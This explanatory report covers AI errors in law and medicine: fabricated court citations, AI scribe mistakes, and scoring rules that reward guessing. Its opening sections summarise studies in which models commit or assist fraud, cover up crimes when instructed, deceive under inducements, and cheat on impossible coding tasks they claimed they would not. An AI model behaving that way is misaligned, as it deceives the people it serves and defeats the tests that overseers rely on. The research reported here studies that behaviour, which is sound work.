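The closest current counterpart is *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026), which tested 20 models on 159 scenarios based on US court cases. Each scenario gives the model a chance to mislead someone about an important fact, or to hide one, but does not tell it to. Fraud rates ranged from near zero for some models to over 40 percent for others. Overall, the models committed or assisted fraud in 3.0 percent of cases when advising a user, 14.7 percent when drafting a message for the user to send, and 21.4 percent when acting directly. A firm that tested a system as an adviser and then let it act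 alone could therefore badly underestimate the risk. Telling the models to obey the law lowered fraud rates, and telling them to maximize profits raised them.

A model that refuses to do wrong in one situation may not refuse in another. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which following instructions to protect a company's profits meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve of 16 models complied in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly every request to cheat on die rolls. Its training may have covered serious crime more thoroughly than petty cheating, or the seriousness of the harm may have mattered.

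*DecepEval* (2026) reports that inducements to deceive raised deception in all nine models it tested, and that some models with low rates under neutral conditions became more deceptive than their rivals. Under these inducements, deception was less common in software tasks where a program could check the result than in medical, legal and financial tasks. Automatic checks during training could explain this difference if they penalized false claims about code, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

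Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when asked about one but cheated in 103 of 120 impossible coding tasks, while two Claude 5.5 models never cheated in 240. These rates are also likely to change quickly. In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat.

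### How scoring can reward a guess

Neither the junior lawyer's firm nor a user who asks an AI system for supporting court decisions wants an invented case, but the system may supply one anyway because of how developers trained and tested it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scoring methods make guessing the best policy. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

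The analysis begins with a model's initial training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests discourage this.

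Suppose a model is 30 percent confident in an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher average score at any confidence above zero, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

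They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and charging t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The average value of a guess at 30 percent confidence is then

(0.3 × 1) − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8 points

At 75 percent confidence, the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3, so answering and abstaining are equally good, and above 75 percent answering is better.

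The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 9 more right and 21 wrong, and scores 79. A developer who goes by the higher score picks the model that makes 21 false statements. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the second model's score drops to 16 and the first model's stays at 70.

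Kalai and colleagues point out that students also bluff in exams, but learn outside school that admitting uncertainty has value. Lawyers learn this harshly in practice. If a false citation harms a lawyer 99 times as much as a good one helps, then by the same formula the lawyer should cite a case only when at least 99 percent sure that it exists. Under ordinary benchmark scoring, that threshold is zero. A model that can search a database makes things up less often, but when the search finds nothing, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

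The mathematics shows which policy earns the highest score, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's fabrication comes from such scoring. Developers can also reward honesty in training, regardless of how public benchmarks score answers. Someone estimating how often a system will invent citations should therefore ask the vendor how "I don't know" was scored in training and testing, and whether anyone checked that cited sources existed.

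### Whether a model can have incentives

Talking about a language model's incentives may be misleading, because incentives influence someone who wants something, and a model may not want anything. An expert who pictures the system as a calculating cheat instead of a conscientious lawyer is still treating it as a person. Nobody has shown that a model thinks about its score and decides to bluff. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, but it warns against using that result to attribute intentions to them.

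The claim about incentives can be restated without assuming that the model wants anything. Training adjusts a model so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. If guesses score better than admissions of ignorance, the model will guess more often, just as a farmer who keeps seed only from the tallest plants will get taller plants. The claim is then about what training selected, and developers can test it by changing the scoring, retraining the model and counting its guesses again.

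This reply works for Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it means the cost model can't give a failure rate for an AI system. For the lawyer, the formula describes a decision, and one could at least try to estimate each term. For an AI system, the gain becomes whatever training scored highly, and penalties and moral cost both become whatever training scored low. The formula is still useful as a list of restraints to look for, because each missing restraint removes a reason to trust the human base rate.

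A system that lacks a human restraint will not necessarily misbehave. The Claude 5.5 models, for example, did not cheat on any of 240 impossible tasks. A system can also show human-like patterns without having human motives. Gemini's reaction to a fine it would never pay may come from the many texts in which people weigh fines against savings.

### When training makes a system stricter than people

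Safety training can discourage dishonesty more strongly than conscience does in many people, in which case the human base rate is too high. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared human and AI advisers dealing with investors who were keen on a dubious investment. The AI models gave in to the investors' enthusiasm less than people did, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction. When the investment showed signs of fraud, human advisers reported holding back warnings in 16 to 26 percent of cases, depending on how strong the signs were, compared with 0 to 7.9 percent for the AI models.

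The models were also more cautious about sound investments, endorsing 44.1 percent of the low-risk ones, while people endorsed 78.3 percent. A bank that expected an AI adviser to fail in the same ways as its staff would spend too much effort looking for suppressed warnings, and might not notice how many good investments the system was turning down.

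## Law: invented court decisions

In March 2023 a New York law firm filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is unusually good evidence of lawyers relying on a human prior, because the judge questioned them under oath about what they had been thinking and published their answers.

### What the lawyers thought had happened

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years of experience and needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz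 turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "a super search engine". Schwartz repeatedly asked it for cases that supported his argument, and it supplied them.

Schwartz looked for one of these cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he looked before filing the brief or a few weeks later. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases either. Schwartz testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished, appealed, or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up."

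All three can explain why a lawyer fails to find a real decision, and one of them might well have been right if a person had supplied the citation. Suppose a search misses 2 percent of real decisions and finds none of the invented ones, and lawyers invent one citation in 100,000. A citation that the search fails to find then has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being invented, so a gap in the database is a far more likely explanation.

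But this citation came from ChatGPT. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that about 25 percent of the case citations produced by GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT at the time, were false. If the starting estimate is 25 percent, the same failed search raises the probability that the case was invented to 94 percent. Someone who has never considered that a case might be invented in effect starts from zero, and no number of failed searches will raise that estimate.

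A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and checked none of the citations. He trusted Schwartz's research after working with him for more than 25 years, but this time ChatGPT had done the research. When the judge ordered the firm to produce the decisions, LoDuca submitted the incomplete excerpts that Schwartz gave him, and he testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the decisions were bogus.

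Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still could not imagine invented cases in early May. By then, Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese*, had read Avianca's brief and had understood that the court could not find the cases either. A limited subscription could explain his own failed search, but not Avianca's brief or the court's failure to find the cases. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them, and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

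So the testimony is weak evidence of what Schwartz believed by May. It is more credible about March, because a lawyer who suspected the cases were false would have been reckless to cite them to an opponent who was sure to look them up. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), other lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they had not known AI could fabricate, or had thought of it as a database like Westlaw. They too had penalties to avoid, but the database comparison explains why a failed search did not alarm them.

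### How rare invention had been

Schwartz's assumption was probably right about lawyers. Castel called the fake cases an unprecedented circumstance. In the closest misconduct he cited, one lawyer had forged a magistrate judge's order, another had used ellipses to change what a decision appeared to mean, and a third had relied on a decision without mentioning that a higher court had thrown it out. Liu and colleagues say that fabricated citations existed before language models but were rare, and give one example, from a federal court in Puerto Rico in 2009. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the 1 in 100,000 above is only an illustration.

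Ordinary citation errors were more familiar. Liu and colleagues built a test for AI citation checkers using excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in some of the excerpts. One checker also found more than ten typing errors that the original lawyers had made. The team was not trying to find every human mistake, so this count does not give an error rate, but it shows that such errors got through in appeal courts, where the team expected careful citation.

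According to a commentary in Above the Law, a legal news site, miscitation and misquotation almost never led to a sanction before ChatGPT, and seldom led anyone to mention Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for the legal basis of what they file. A lawyer who couldn't find a cited case then had good reason to suspect that the page number was wrong. Judges may have reasoned the same way, in which case the record of sanctions would omit some earlier invented cases.

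### The forecast that publicity would stop it

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it naive to have assumed that lawyers would learn from *Mata*. The assumption had seemed reasonable because newspapers around the world covered the case. Willison himself wrote in 2023 that the story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals".

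He changed his mind because of a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris. Charlotin started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often material invented by AI reached the courts. Willison found 116 cases on it on 25 May 2025, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December. The list's page, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, showed 1,455 in May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 in October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave 2,334 in late November.

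| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill downloaded in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves, who had less reason than lawyers to have heard of *Mata*. Willison's forecast was about professionals, so the 587 entries that involved a lawyer are a fairer test of it. There were 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. At the end of 2024 the forecast would still have looked quite good, although Charlotin had not yet started his list and may have missed some early cases.

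The warning failed partly because many more people began using AI. A survey described in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) found that 96 percent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

Even a personal warning does not always stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised that it would not happen again. He then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", as a judge on the state's supreme court put it. Other lawyers have told courts that they did not have time to check. Publicity raises the expected penalty for cheating, which should deter lawyers who weigh that penalty, but it does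 little to deter someone who believes the citations are real.

### Cases without a denominator

It is tempting to read the growth of Charlotin's list as a rising failure rate. But the number of cases on the list depends on four things:

cases listed = filings drafted with AI × share with false material × share that someone catches × share that lead to a ruling Charlotin finds

The number of briefs with invented cases depends on how many briefs are drafted with AI, which nobody knows, and on the share of those that contain an invented case. Only the share describes the AI system and the care of the person using it. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and 1 percent contain an invented case, and the next year they file 100,000 and 0.5 percent do. The number of bad briefs rises from 100 to 500 while the rate falls by half.

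*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the roughly 955 US cases on the list by the approximately 40 million US court cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that some bad citations go unnoticed. The larger problem is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, so a firm can't use this rate to estimate how often its AI-drafted briefs will contain an invented case.

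Charlotin himself thinks the problem is not major. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, but his list has no denominator, so it cannot establish that either. He also sees signs of improvement, which he largely credits to better AI models and tools. He logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

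Some of that decline may disappear as he finds more rulings. The list held 2,203 cases when *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) consulted it in October, 1,264 from 2026 and about 940 from earlier years. At the end of December 2025 it had held about 712, so more than 200 of the older cases must have been added later. Courts may also be writing fewer rulings about a problem that no longer surprises them, or lawyers may be checking more. The quarterly figures are the best sign so far that fewer inventions are being caught, but they don't show which of the four factors changed.

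Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's list that involved lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms in these cases, half were solo practices and 40 percent had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the false material in 56 percent of cases and the defence in 31 percent. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, ChatGPT in 18 of them and Westlaw's AI tools in six.

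A partner at a large firm would be wrong to conclude that only small firms have this problem, since the sample includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. Small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally at risk. Large firms may also have more people to check a brief before it is filed, in which case their AI tools could invent just as many decisions without a judge ever seeing them. We also can't infer from the counts of 18 and six that ChatGPT is three times as unreliable as Westlaw's tools, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each.

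Differences between countries partly reflect how easily Charlotin can find rulings. He told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to access there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, listed 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by the end of October, but that does not mean British lawyers or their AI tools are more reliable.

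### What tests of the systems have found

To measure an error rate, someone has to give a system a known number of tasks and check every result. Magesh, Surani and colleagues did this in 2024 with legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, searching a database and then writing an answer from what they find. Vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

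In those figures, Magesh and colleagues counted invented cases as well as answers that got the law wrong or cited a real case for a point it did not support. A lawyer who had learned from *Mata* only to check that cited cases exist would find the real decision and miss the error.

General chatbots did worse in an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that hallucination rates in that study ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Those questions were about specific federal cases, and the specialist tools were given a different test, so the gap between the two sets of figures doesn't measure how much a database helps.

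Nobody seems to have repeated the Magesh test on the tools that lawyers use now. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58 percent correctly and the LexisNexis one 64 percent, while answering yes every time would have scored 50 percent. The two tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's reported 596 provisions that did not match the answer key, while the LexisNexis tool found only 29 percent of the provisions in it. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

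The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling these laws, but Afane and colleagues found that the lawyers had missed some. STARA, a research system, scored 83 percent against the key, but 92 percent after the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes. They did not do this for the commercial tools, whose real scores may be somewhat different. Anyone who assumed that federal lawyers would leave nothing out underestimated how often people fail at long, repetitive searches.

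The most useful series of measurements of invented citations comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate of false citations fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A lawyer who extrapolated from the early part of that decline would have expected almost no false citations by 2025.

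Small rates matter because a brief contains many citations, and the risks add up like the unlikely mishaps that delay a building. If a brief has 20 independent citations, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − rate)²⁰

This gives 22 percent for the best GPT-4o version and 74 percent for GPT-5.1. False citations probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. But newer models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which are harder to check.

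Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. Charlotin's falling quarterly figures are evidence against that, at least for now, and GPT-5.1 is already a year old. The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If these errors are harder to catch, Charlotin's list could shrink even if briefs do not improve.

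### What a lawyer should have asked first

Schwartz needed to know where ChatGPT would get cases before he asked it for any. Had he learned that it could write a citation without searching any collection of decisions, he would have had no reason to expect every case to exist. He eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The answer was that the case was real and available on Westlaw, but this was more text from the same model, so it could not serve as a check.

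The next question is how many of the system's citations are false when someone looks them up. Schwartz told the court that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's research service, and he had failed to find *Varghese*. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but one failure among them was a good reason to look up every other case in the brief.

A lawyer also has to know how complete the database is. Liu and colleagues gave AI checkers 132 correct citations that CourtListener, a free collection of US decisions, did not return. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. Gemini often made the opposite mistake from Schwartz, who assumed that cases he could not find were real but missing from the database.

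Finding a cited case shows only that it exists. Hicks recommends reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument, and using a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to see whether it is still good law. No database will flag a needless concession, so a lawyer who knows the client and the case has to read the whole brief.

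## Medicine: errors that clinical checks were not built for

Doctors, like lawyers, are responsible for what they sign, and many now sign notes that an AI scribe has drafted. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and writes a clinical note for the doctor to check. How closely doctors check these notes depends on which mistakes they expect.

Meijer and de Jong (2026), who work in the cardiology department of the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam, write in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after only a quick scan. They found this habit unsafe with AI drafts. Their AI scribe turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and rendered *nebivolol*, a heart drug, as a remark that the patient reported no fun. After a patient described having cancer, it once added advice to continue chemotherapy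 to a cardiology note. According to Meijer and de Jong, doctors easily miss such mistakes because they don't expect them.

The quick scan is a habit based on the errors humans tend to make. It may work well enough for junior doctors, whose mistakes a specialist knows. Meijer and de Jong give no error rate, and they wrote their account after changing their minds. But unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, they faced no penalty that might have biased it. They still recommend the scribe, which cut documentation time by about 30 percent in their clinic's first evaluation.

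### Text written during silence

A person who types up a recording may mishear a word or skip a phrase, but does not write new sentences while nobody is speaking. The usual measure of transcription quality suits a typist's mistakes. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, give the formula:

word error rate = (words substituted + words inserted + words deleted) / words actually spoken

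Suppose a system transcribes 100 sentences of 15 words each perfectly, but adds one invented sentence of 15 words. Its word error rate is 15/1,500, or 1 percent, the same as if it had got 15 scattered words wrong. Even the best of the six commercial services that Mei and colleagues tested in 2023 had a rate of 6 percent for speakers without a language disorder, so an extra percentage point would hardly stand out. When nobody speaks, the rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken.

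The choice of measure is only indirect evidence of what its users expected, but a measure like this can hide the errors that Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found by another method in *Careless Whisper*. They used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice in spring 2023 and looked for differences, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next.

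In 1.4 percent of the recordings, Whisper added text that nobody had said. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that was the same in both transcriptions of a recording. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", a transcript added a description of softened butter in a mixing bowl. About 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but nothing in a transcript marks a whole sentence as invented.

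Those figures are now out of date, because by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 affected recordings still produced invented text. Five rival services produced none on the same recordings, so Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI.

Later tests on audio without speech suggest that the problem is more general. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues gave Whisper recordings that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3 percent of them, often a stock phrase of the kind found in subtitles. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four newer systems, none of them Whisper, wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of a set of noise recordings. A system trained to recognize uncertain audio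 wrote text for 4.5 percent.

A clinic should not expect rates like these, because most of a consultation is speech and a product can remove silence before transcribing. But the gap between 1.4 and 40 percent shows how much the rate depends on the recording. In Koenecke and colleagues' test, Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of recordings of people with aphasia, who pause more, and in 1.2 percent of the other recordings. A hospital that tested a scribe only on fluent speakers could underestimate the rate for its stroke patients with aphasia.

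Clinicians can also expect AI systems to invent more than they do. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* reports junior doctors' views on AI notes from a simulated ward round. One doctor remembered a bleep going off and a lot of background noise, and was "really surprised" that the noise had added nothing to the note. This is only one remark, but the doctor's expectation was too pessimistic for that system on that occasion.

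### Notes that look complete

In summer 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe and checked 356 of the notes it drafted for them, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18 percent of the drafts left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5 percent contained made-up information. In 5.3 percent, the physician found an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. In the vendor's editing data for 960 notes, physicians had left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Some of these may have needed no changes, but any errors in them went uncorrected.

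*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error it found. In 31.3 percent of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided, lowers the share to 24.8 percent.

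Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. A doctor who reads a colleague's note can normally assume that an examination described in it took place, because the colleague was there and would have to lie to record one that didn't happen. A scribe can produce the same text from the patient's description of a rash. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

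The figure of one note in three depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instructions to an AI reviewer with lenient ones and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes had a confirmed error. One doctor upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the strict review, and another upheld 12 of 12. But both also thought every rejected error they saw was genuine. The strict review may have missed many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree with whatever someone asks them to confirm.

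The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes. As with citations in a brief, a low rate per item can produce a high rate per document. If the errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least one.

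Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits. The study may have used a very strict standard for hallucinations, but a clinician who assumes that human notes contain almost no unsupported statements could be wrong about people as well as AI. RT's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a separate comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians, in which the AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality.

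Clinicians who use AI scribes often rely on their own checks to catch errors. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked every note before submission. Checking notes has worked well for older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of the field, reports that it cut the share of speech-recognition notes with significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

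The evidence on other kinds of error is less encouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, and another in which clinicians found about half of the omissions even with the source document beside them. These tasks differed from reviewing dictation, so the figures don't show how much worse doctors are at checking AI notes. But a doctor may notice a misheard drug name because it looks odd on the page, and has no such cue when an allergy is missing.

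The signing clinician is an especially important check in England. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use in the health service, none of them regulated as a medical device.

### Answers without an image

An examiner who tests radiologists on X-rays does not need to check how they would score without the images, because a radiologist who received no image would say so. Tests of AI systems have often used the same format, which suggests that their designers expected a model to report a missing image too, although some designers did try to remove questions that could be answered from the wording alone.

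Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked models about images without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing scan or photograph, it reported disease more often than a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common findings. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a model could therefore diagnose skin cancer anyway.

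The team then measured how much of its benchmark score a model kept without images. If a model gets 80 percent right with images and 60 percent without, it keeps 60/80, or 75 percent, of its score. Across six benchmarks, the four models kept 70 to 80 percent on average. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark by more than 10 percent on average.

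This means that a model can match a radiologist's score without having the radiologist's skill. The larger models may still use images when they have them, and some of the score would remain without images because random guessing among four options would get 25 percent right. The obvious control is to repeat the test without images, but the result depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, so that version of the control would understate how much of its score came from the text.

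Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested models built on ten base models. Before this training, they answered 45 to 88 percent of questions that came with a blank or wrong image, and afterward they answered 3 to 18 percent. They no longer answered when the image was blank. The remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. A radiologist might not notice a swapped chest X-ray either. The training also made the models decline some questions that had the correct image.

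### What radiologists did with a better prediction

Even when an AI system reads an image well, doctors may misjudge how much its opinion should change their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored these estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

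The AI predictions were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists took the AI predictions into account and moved their own estimates towards them. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability to 31 percent. If the AI reports the same shadow and nothing else, the probability should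 stay at 31 percent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will get 64 percent.

This evidence comes from what experts did, so it doesn't depend on their memory, but it shows less clearly what they believed. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI or combined probabilities badly. A colleague's opinion on the same X-ray would also overlap with the radiologist's own, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. The researchers calculate that, as long as the mistakes persist, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

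### Advice with something missing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counted an error when an AI system recommended a harmful medical action or omitted a needed one. People who worry about medical advice from AI may picture the first kind of error, and some earlier safety tests also focused on it, giving models overtly dangerous prompts. The study based its 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

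The current version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who checks such advice only for wrong statements could find none and still miss a test that the patient needs.

Experience with human error is a fairly good guide here. Wu and colleagues note that omissions also contribute disproportionately to the harm from human error, so a clinician who expected AI to fail the same way would have been closer to the truth than one who looked only for dangerous recommendations.

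The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. The automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out its good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the AI's. As with the radiologists, the quality of the AI's advice poorly predicted how well doctors would do with it.

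### What a trial found in breast screening

Neither known AI failures nor optimistic forecasts tell us how many cancers a particular screening programme would find if its radiologists worked with AI. A doctor who knew about invented examinations, imaginary scans and radiologists who gained nothing from good predictions might reasonably expect AI to make cancer screening worse. An optimist could quote the 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that opens Agarwal and colleagues' paper. Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them.

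A Swedish trial measured this directly by randomly assigning women, between April 2021 and December 2022, either to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The analysis covered 105,915 women. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and it also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

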